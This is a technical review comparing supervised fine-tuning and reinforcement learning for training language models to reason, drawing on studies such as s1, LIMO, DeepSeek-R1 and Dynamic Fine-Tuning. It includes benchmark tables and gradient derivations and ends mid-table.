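Mathematical reasoning looked like a harder case, since OpenAI credited the success of its o1 models to large-scale RL. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried SFT on 1,000 examples instead. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They dropped the questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring long solutions. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

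They also made the model reason for longer at test time. When it was about to end its reasoning, software suppressed the stop marker and added the word "Wait". This raised the score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same student on 817 examples. They began with tens of millions of problems and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They then gathered solutions from human experts and several models, and selected those that explained the difficult steps and included frequent checks for errors.

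*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares SFT and RL on models of the same size. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model by RL for over 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, its much larger reasoning model.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Large-scale RL | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek's 32B RL model | Over 10,000 RL steps | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
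| s1-32B | SFT, 1,000 examples | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO | SFT, 817 examples | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek's 32B distilled model | SFT, about 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large-scale RL | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

DeepSeek's distilled model beat its RL model on all three tests, scoring 57.2% to the RL model's 40.2% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. This is strong evidence that a developer who already has R1 should train a smaller model on R1's solutions before trying RL on it. But the comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, and DeepSeek cautioned that further progress might still need larger-scale RL.

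Models trained on the small datasets did well in mathematics but less well in science, where s1-32B trailed o1-preview by about 14 points and LIMO by about 7. Scores from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Muennighoff and colleagues measured their starting model at 26.7% on AIME 2024, while Ye and colleagues measured the same model at 16.5%.

### Newer results on both sides

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite of what DeepSeek found. They trained a range of models on the same mathematics questions, using either RL (GRPO) or SFT on a teacher model's solutions. The teacher for most of them was an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B. RL gave higher average accuracy across three tests than SFT for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For models of up to three billion parameters, they also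 tried SFT followed by RL, which did best.

The results may disagree because the teachers differed in strength. R1 could solve many problems that a 32-billion-parameter model was unlikely to master through its own attempts. Qwen2.5-14B was a much weaker teacher, so its students had less to gain from copying it. The number of answers may also matter. Hou and colleagues found that, to match RL, SFT needed about as many answers as RL used. Javaheri and colleagues say only that they used the same questions.

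SFT did better in a study of software commands. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose the right function but write its arguments in the wrong language. For example, a user asks in Spanish to add "pan sin gluten" to an order, and the model enters "gluten-free bread". They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Spanish requests, using a total of 832 examples for training and testing. They split the data in two ways, with functions from training appearing in 17% of the test cases in one split and 6% in the other. The table shows the percentage of calls with the right function and arguments.

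| Training | 17% split, equal training | 17% split, best checkpoint | 6% split, equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | – | 22.2 |
| SFT | 40.4 | 67.4 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 54.0 | 61.3 | 45.6 |

With about the same amount of training, GRPO beat SFT on both splits. When the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint on validation data, SFT scored 12 points higher than GRPO on the first split. They don't report this comparison for the second split, where GRPO's lead had been larger. Another table gives GRPO's best checkpoint a score of 66.9, which would nearly erase SFT's lead, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. SFT also lowered accuracy on English mathematics problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged.

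*Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026) compares SFT and RL on competition programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B initially solved 5.9% of them. SFT on tested solutions from Claude, Codex and Grok lowered this to 2.9%, while RL raised it to 7.4%. But the test had only 68 problems, so these scores represent four, two and five solved problems, which is far too few to rank the methods.

Kim's evidence that SFT did harm is somewhat better. Students of two sizes learned from each of the three teachers, in six separate runs, and every run lowered the score on 150 easier problems by between 2 and 7.4 points. Kim gives no RL score on those problems, so RL might have done no better.

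### Did the demonstrations depend on RL?

Many of the successful demonstrations came from models already trained with RL. DeepSeek trained its distilled model on R1's solutions, which also formed part of LIMO's pool. Ye and colleagues used R1 to decide which problems were hard enough to include in LIMO. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that s1.1, an improved version of s1, used R1's solutions in place of Gemini's. When Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues found that SFT matched or beat RL, their demonstrations also came from RL-trained models.

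In these cases, SFT may only have transferred abilities that another model learned through RL. The developer who trains on the demonstrations can skip RL, but someone had to run it first. To show that RL was unnecessary, researchers would have to get equally good results from SFT on demonstrations from people, or from models that hadn't learned to reason through RL.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to the same 50 competition problems from a reasoning model (QwQ-32B-Preview), an ordinary chat model prompted to think aloud (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), and a group of volunteers who had competed in mathematics when they were younger. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested each resulting model on 256 harder problems, with 64 attempts at each.

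| Demonstrations | Number | Average score | Score by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Reasoning model, wrong final answers | 50 | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| Chat model | 4,953 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Chat model, with self-checks added | 4,953 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| Volunteers, first version | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Volunteers, fourth version | 50 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Volunteers, edited by the chat model | 50 | 10.0 | 15.6 |

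The student learned more from 50 of the reasoning model's solutions than from nearly 5,000 of the chat model's. Without any fine-tuning, the base model scored 5.4% with 20 of the reasoning model's solutions in its prompt. The student learned almost nothing from the volunteers' solutions. The volunteers revised their work three times, marking their wrong turns, adding simple special cases, and putting the steps in the order someone would discover them, but none of this raised the student's score.

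It isn't obvious what the volunteers' solutions lacked. They were nearly as long as the reasoning model's. The reasoning model's solutions still worked as training examples when their final answers were wrong or when the researchers deleted phrases such as "but wait". Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for the student to learn a consistent method from 50 examples.

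*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also found that models learned nearly as much from flawed reasoning as from correct reasoning. The models improved substantially even when they could already solve every training problem. These findings fit Ren and colleagues' result with Countdown, where the demonstrations also seemed to teach a way of working through problems.

When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned LIMO's starting model on a larger set of 100,000 mostly human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

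These results support the idea that good reasoning demonstrations depend on earlier RL, but they don't prove it. Alibaba hadn't disclosed how it trained QwQ-32B-Preview, so we can only infer that RL contributed to those 50 solutions. The chat model had also been trained with some RL, although not to reason at length. Nobody has tested training on thousands of human solutions written in one consistent style, which Du and colleagues still think could work.

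For other skills, RL clearly wasn't necessary. People wrote LIMA's demonstrations and the function calls behind the tool-use study, and SFT on them was competitive with RL. Some of this data still contained the kind of judgment a reward provides. For example, the Stack Exchange answers in LIMA were the top answers to their questions, with scores of at least 10 from the site's users.

### What each method costs

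SFT on a small dataset takes very little compute once the dataset exists. Training s1-32B on 1,000 examples took 7 GPU hours, while training on all 59,000 took 394 and gave similar scores. But Muennighoff and colleagues had to generate all 59,000 solutions before they could choose the best 1,000. A model trained on a random 1,000 scored only 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for one trained on the selected examples.

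For each of their 50 problems, Du and colleagues generated 512 solutions and kept one. If the rest were about as long as the 3,400-token solutions they kept, they generated roughly 87 million tokens to get a 170,000-token training set. RL also requires generating many answers, but other developers can reuse a finished set of demonstrations.

SFT also works better when the teacher's reasoning is visible. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested how much this matters for a model that carries out tasks on websites. The student model completed 41.5% of tasks when it learned from the teacher's full reasoning and actions, and 33.6% when it learned from the actions alone. It completed only 31.0% when each passage of reasoning was cut to 500 characters, perhaps because it learned to stop reasoning partway through.

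Many developers can't get full reasoning from the best models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide only summaries of it. Kim points out that these companies' terms also restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models.

RL doesn't need a teacher, but it needs a way to score every rollout, and a crude score can waste much of the training. In the tool-use study, GRPO's best checkpoint reached 43.3% with a simple reward that gave no credit for partly correct arguments, and 55.3% with one that graded each argument separately. *SWE-Lego* (2026) identifies a shortage of software engineering tasks that can be run and tested as a bottleneck for RL, and instead uses SFT on 18,000 validated records of expert agents at work. Its version of Qwen3-32B fixed 52.6% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, though the study doesn't show what RL would have achieved from the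 same starting point.

SFT can sometimes work without a checker. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of s1's training solutions correct, and the student still improved greatly. How much wrong solutions hurt probably depends on what the student has to learn. They did little harm when a student was learning a way of reasoning. But in an earlier experiment, where a model trained on its own programs, its gains were proportional to the share of those programs that were correct.

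Choosing when to stop training can matter as much as choosing the method. In the tool-use study, picking the best checkpoint added 27 points to SFT's score and only 4 to GRPO's. The researchers chose checkpoints by scoring the model's function calls on validation data, so SFT also needed a checker. Zhou and colleagues had to pick LIMA's checkpoint by hand because its answers improved while its predictions of held-out text got worse.

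### When curated demonstrations have won

Small sets of demonstrations have worked when the model had already learned most of what it needed. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size as LIMO but pretrained on less high-quality mathematical material, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for LIMO. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that the solutions that greatly improved the 32-billion-parameter model left the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions no better than an ordinary chat model.

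With larger datasets, SFT has outperformed RL when the teacher could do much more than the student was likely to discover through RL. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) likewise describes SFT on the reasoning of large RL-trained models as cheaper and more effective than RL for smaller, weaker models, which rarely produce a correct answer to reinforce. When the teacher was only moderately better than the student, as in the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, RL usually outperformed SFT.

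SFT has also competed well with RL when there was little to discover. In the tool-use study, the correct argument usually appeared in the user's request, and the student only had to learn to copy it without translating it. Even there, SFT needed a well-chosen checkpoint, and the split where it beat RL was the one that shared more functions with the training data.

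## What does each stage add when supervised fine-tuning comes first?

SFT gets a model to produce some correct answers, and RL then reinforces them until the model produces them much more reliably. A model that almost never solves a problem learns almost nothing from RL, but a few thousand demonstrations can raise its success rate enough for RL to work. The SFT version with the highest score isn't always the best starting point, because RL also depends on variation in the model's answers. Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve in many tries.

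### Why RL needs some successes

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, because every advantage is zero. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, a group of eight contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with a success | Rollouts needed for an even chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 693 |
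| 1% | 7.7% | 69 |
| 10% | 57% | 7 |

If each RL update samples eight rollouts for each of 32 problems, and each rollout has a 0.1% chance of success, about 77% of updates will contain no success. If SFT first raised the success rate to 10%, the share of problems with at least one successful rollout would be about 70 times as large. This lack of early successes is the cold-start problem, and it explains why Chu and colleagues' runs without SFT failed. Partial credit can help, but a reward for correct formatting teaches only the format.

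In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with little mathematical reasoning in its pretraining data, on about 46,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it with RL (GRPO) on the same problems. The training reward was about 60% when RL began. With two methods that mixed demonstrations and rollouts from the beginning, the reward started near zero and never rose above 30% in 500 steps. On five mathematics tests, the model averaged 33.9% after SFT and 43.7% after RL, while the two mixed methods averaged 14.4% and 15.6%.

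### RL without demonstrations

A strong enough base model can skip the SFT stage. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by running GRPO directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. The reward depended only on the final answer and the required format. Over 10,400 updates, each using 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it more often checked its work and tried other approaches.

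The starting score of 15.6% matters because the base model could already solve some hard problems. DeepSeek had first tried RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they did not improve meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models mostly repeated themselves. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends large base models for this kind of training, but it also reports that RL worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics. After RL, that model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-tuned version.

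R1-Zero had no SFT stage, but it had probably seen worked solutions in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a good deal of reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. This is less of a concern in the Qwen experiment. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the Qwen model can't have learned long reasoning by copying one.

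### What a small SFT stage changed in R1

R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on thousands of demonstrations. To make them, it sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. DeepSeek calls its reasons "primarily product-driven", so it didn't add SFT because RL had too few successes to learn from.

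Three more stages followed: RL on reasoning, SFT on a larger mixture that included writing and other general tasks, and RL with both automatic checks and reward models. The table gives percentage scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
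|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after first SFT | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after first RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after second SFT | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first SFT stage brought the model to 59.0% on AIME, nearly four times the base model's score, before R1 itself had undergone any RL. It also made the model much better at following instructions than R1-Zero. The next stage, RL on reasoning, added 15 points on AIME but almost nothing on IFEval.

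The final R1 model was only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME and worse on GPQA-Diamond. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, it scored 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. For a base model this strong, the demonstrations mainly improved readability and general usefulness, and they may have weakened reasoning. But DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance in a separate test, so SFT may not account for the whole decline.

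### Pass@k

The dispute about what RL adds depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers usually sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of them include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

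With one correct answer in ten, pass@5 is 50%.

A model can improve on pass@1 while getting worse on pass@$k$ for large $k$. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems, and RL produces a model that always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 70%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 70%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better in one try on mathematics, programming and problems with images, but their base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version within 128 tries. During one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one try rose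 from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell steadily.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved at least once. The base model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also held for programming problems, where a solution is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

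The RL-trained model did worse than the base model only partly because its answers were less varied. Raising its temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still did better. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

Distillation, which here means SFT on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. The fine-tuned version solved clearly more problems at every number of tries. They conclude that a teacher can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas the RL methods they tested only made the model's existing ones more likely.

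But R1 was itself trained with RL. Yue and colleagues' main experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so they can't show whether RL gave R1 new ways of reasoning or whether its much larger base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already had them.

Their evidence that the base model could already produce every solution the RL-trained model produces is also weak. They measured the probability the base model assigned to such solutions, but only for two problems. And pass@256 can't distinguish a problem that a model never solves from one that it solves once in 10,000 tries.

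### Longer runs and new combinations

Later work found cases where RL went further. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL, a 2025 study in which longer and more stable RL training improved success on tasks where the base model had failed completely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion for RL that uses a curriculum, a planned order of training problems that typically runs from easy to hard.

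Some gains come from combining skills. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which RL taught models new combinations of basic skills that earlier training had not demonstrated. They also cite a finding that RL goes beyond the base model only when the task and the training data meet specific conditions. That would fit the experiment described earlier, in which RL taught almost no two-step tasks to models that knew only single-step ones.

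The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in 1,000 tries. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the ten-step problem about 60% of the time. RL has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now do something it could almost never do before.

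This also limits what a developer can learn from pass@k. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 tries is of little use without a way to pick out the correct answer. Yue and colleagues measured what particular RL runs did to particular models, and left open whether more training would change the outcome.

### When a high SFT score misleads

Developers often choose the SFT version with the best test score for RL. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

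Repeating the same examples during SFT was one cause of worse results after RL. Eight epochs of SFT gave a better score than two before RL, but a worse one after it. Ren and colleagues found that eight epochs worked well for SFT alone, so the right amount of SFT depends on whether RL will follow. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT substantially raised the model's score before RL, but more SFT led to worse results afterward.

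Short demonstrations were another cause. They resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its score rises. But models trained on the shortest examples gained less from RL and finished behind models trained on randomly selected examples.

Two other measures predicted the outcome better: pass@64 and the loss on held-out demonstrations, which rises when a model overfits its training examples. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the SFT models matched their ranking after RL, where 1 is a perfect match.

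| What varied in SFT | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't fairly compare models trained on different kinds of examples, so Kang and colleagues used it only when the examples came from the same source. Pass@64 works in both cases, probably because it measures how many problems the model still solves at least occasionally, and RL depends on those occasional correct rollouts. But it takes a lot of compute, since the model must generate at least 64 answers to each problem. All these experiments used GRPO on mathematics, so the measures may work less well with other RL algorithms or subjects.

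A calculation by RRV and colleagues suggests why overconfidence is a problem. When a policy gradient step reinforces a token with probability $1-\varepsilon$, that probability changes in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. If the token is instead one of $N$ equally likely tokens, its probability changes in proportion to $\frac{1}{N}(1-\frac{1}{N})$. The factor is 0.0001 for a token at 99% and 0.19 for one of four equally likely tokens, which is nearly 2,000 times as large. When SFT has made a model almost certain of its next token, a reward or penalty therefore barely changes that token's probability.

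### Varied solutions from the model itself

RRV and colleagues tried to prepare Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct for RL by showing it several ways to solve each problem. The model wrote its own solutions to about 7,100 GSM8K problems, without a stronger teacher. The prompts were based on the mathematician George Pólya's advice on problem solving, such as working backward or splitting a problem into parts. The researchers kept up to 64 correct solutions per problem, each using a different approach, fine-tuned the model on them and then ran GRPO.

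For comparison, they also tried RL alone and RL after STaR, the earlier method of fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers. The table gives average pass@64 on six mathematics tests.

| SFT data | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| STaR | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 16 approaches per problem | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 64 approaches per problem | 48.2 | 47.6 |

RL alone reduced the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Fine-tuning on the varied solutions first prevented this, but most of the gain in pass@64 came before RL.

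Before RL, the model trained with STaR averaged 13.0% in a single try, against 11.5% for the model trained on 64 approaches. After RL, the STaR model solved 58.1% of MATH-500 problems within two tries, while the model trained on 32 approaches solved 59.7%. This is a small example of the mismatch that Kang and colleagues describe.

The variety of solutions mattered more than the number of problems. With 7,408 examples in total, fine-tuning on 16 solutions to each of 463 problems led to results about 7% better after RL, in relative terms, than fine-tuning on one solution to each of 7,408 problems. When the varied solutions had wrong final answers, the model did worse on all six tests than it did with RL alone. Du and colleagues had found wrong answers harmless, but their examples came from a strong reasoning model.

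RL also seemed to make the model combine approaches more often. RRV and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the approaches in one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. In the version trained on 16 approaches, the number of solutions that used more than one approach rose from 7 (23.3%) before RL to 17 (56.7%) after it.

### Training on both at once

SFT and RL can be combined in a single stage. Fu and colleagues' method, SRFT, trains on demonstrations and the model's own rollouts in every update. It adds an SFT loss on the demonstrations to an RL loss on both the demonstrations and the rollouts.

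The weights on SFT and on the model's own correct rollouts depend on the entropy $H$ of the model's token probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. The SFT weight is $0.5e^{-H}$ and the rollout weight is $0.1e^{H}$, so they are 0.5 and 0.1 at $H=0$, and 0.18 and 0.27 at $H=1$. Demonstrations therefore affect an uncertain model less, and a confident model gets less reinforcement for answers it already favors.

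Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 500 steps on the same 46,000 problems that Limozin and colleagues later used. SRFT averaged 59.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 54.3% for SFT, 49.3% for GRPO and 54.5% for SFT followed by GRPO. The paper's main table implies 59.5% for SRFT because it gives a higher score on one test. Fixing either entropy weight at 1 lowered the score by three or four points.

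The comparison's weak point is its SFT baseline, to which RL added a surprisingly small 0.2 points. Limozin and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had used an SFT learning rate ten times lower than in comparable studies. When they repeated the SFT run with Fu and colleagues' settings, it averaged 48.3% on six tests, and with better settings it reached 53.8%. They also found two software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines in several papers on similar mixed methods. The more serious bug made the optimizer use only the first part of each batch.

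With a properly tuned first stage, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for SRFT's published scores. SFT followed by only 50 steps of RL averaged 55.6%. SRFT still scored higher on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5% to 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues note that mixed training might still help if it started from a well-trained SFT model, but none of the papers included that test.

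The order of the stages has a clearer effect. In an earlier comparison by Fu and colleagues, SFT followed by RL averaged 52.5%, while RL followed by SFT averaged 37.4%, lower than the 49.4% for RL alone. R1 also had an SFT stage after RL, but its AIME score went up. This difference may be because DeepSeek took its reasoning examples for that stage from its own RL-trained model, whereas Fu and colleagues used another model's solutions.

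## Is supervised fine-tuning a special case of reinforcement learning?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can be written as a special case of reinforcement learning (RL). Its gradient equals a policy gradient in which only an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward, and the reward is larger the less likely the model was to write that copy. Researchers have used this equality to design changes to the SFT loss, some of which greatly improve results in mathematics but can make new facts harder to learn. The two methods are still not interchangeable, because in RL the model has to find the good answers that SFT provides from the start.

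### Rewriting the SFT gradient

Suppose a prompt $x$ has a single demonstration $y^*$. SFT moves the parameters in the direction that raises the demonstration's log-probability fastest, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. A policy gradient instead averages over the model's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Wu and colleagues, in *On the Generalization of SFT*, connect the two by importance sampling, a standard way to turn an average over one distribution into an average over another. The first step is to write the SFT direction as a sum over all possible answers, with a factor $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ that is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else:

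$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ turns the sum into an average over the model's answers. The result is a policy gradient with the reward

$$r_{\text{SFT}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) & \text{if } y=y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Supervised fine-tuning can be written as reinforcement learning that rewards only an exact match with the training answer. The reward for a match is 1 divided by the model's probability of that answer. The two methods' gradients are equal if the reward is treated as a fixed number at each step, although it changes as the model learns.

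Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.1. An SFT step on the correct answer changes their logits in proportion to (+0.7, −0.6, −0.1). If RL gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.3. The average RL step is each answer's probability times its advantage, or (+0.21, −0.18, −0.03), which is 0.3 times the SFT step. Raising the reward from 1 to 1/0.3 makes the two steps equal. The steps point the same way only because there is one correct answer. If there were a second, RL would raise its probability, while SFT on the first would lower it.

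### How much unlikely answers count

If there is one correct answer and the model gives it probability $p$, the SFT step for that answer's logit is $1-p$ and the average RL step is $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the correct answer | SFT step | Average RL step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT changes the model most on the demonstrated answers it was least likely to give, while RL barely changes the probability of such answers because the model rarely samples them. This helps SFT teach something new, but it also means that a typo or odd phrase in a demonstration can have a strong effect on the model.

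Wu and colleagues argue that dividing by a small probability makes the gradient too large and training unstable. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, call the same effect "gradient explosion". But *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the chance of sampling the answer cancels the division, so the gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded. In the table, the SFT step never exceeds 1. The gradient estimate would vary wildly only if someone estimated the average by sampling, which SFT doesn't do. At a probability of 0.001, about 999 rollouts in 1,000 would then contribute nothing and one would have a weight of 1,000. The identity does show that SFT gives unlikely answers far more relative weight than RL does.

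### Equal gradients from different information

To carry out SFT as actual RL, a developer would have to sample answers until the model happened to write the demonstration word for word. If the model gives each token of a 100-token demonstration a probability of 0.9, this would take about 38,000 rollouts on average. For 1,000 tokens, it would take more than $10^{45}$. SFT skips this search because someone has already supplied the answer. But the implied reward is much less informative than a check of whether the answer is correct, since it gives zero to a correct solution that differs from the demonstration by one word.

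Rewriting supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning doesn't remove exposure bias either. The rewriting can also be done token by token, averaging over the tokens the model might write next, but *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* notes that the text before each token still comes from the demonstrator.

SFT and RL become the same procedure when the model writes the training answers itself. *Limite 1B* (2026) shows that SFT on a model's own fresh correct answers updates the model in the same direction as REINFORCE with a pass-or-fail reward and no baseline. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that the sizes of the two updates differ only by a factor equal to the share of answers that were correct. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the RL update is a quarter the size of the SFT update on those two. The updates no longer match if correct answers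 from another source are added, because the terms for those answers need importance weights.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues propose multiplying the SFT loss by the model's probability of the demonstration, treated as a constant, to cancel the division. The gradient then becomes $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, so training maximizes the probability itself instead of its logarithm. In the three-answer example, this gives exactly the RL step.

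For long answers this version fails, because the probability of the whole answer is so small that almost nothing remains of the loss. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), therefore multiplies each token's loss by that token's own probability:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

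Here sg ("stop gradient") means training treats the factor as a constant. A token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%. This requires changing one line of code.

They trained five models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
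|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

DFT also did well on answers the model had written itself. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four answers to each of 100,000 questions and kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. The model scored 24.0% after ordinary SFT on these answers, 35.4% after DFT on them, and 32.0% after a GRPO run.

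The identity explains less of this success than it seems to. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers, which matches RL exactly, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8%, no better than before training. The token-by-token version instead maximizes the expected number of tokens the model would get right if it always continued from the demonstrator's text.

A simpler explanation is that DFT stops the model from copying incidental wording. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let". SFT raised the probabilities of unlikely tokens in general, whereas DFT raised the probabilities of some tokens and lowered those of others.

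The size of the gain also depends on how researchers test the models. When Gan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same number of NuminaMath examples, DFT's lead was much smaller.

| Test | SFT, Wu and colleagues | DFT, Wu and colleagues | SFT, Gan and colleagues | DFT, Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
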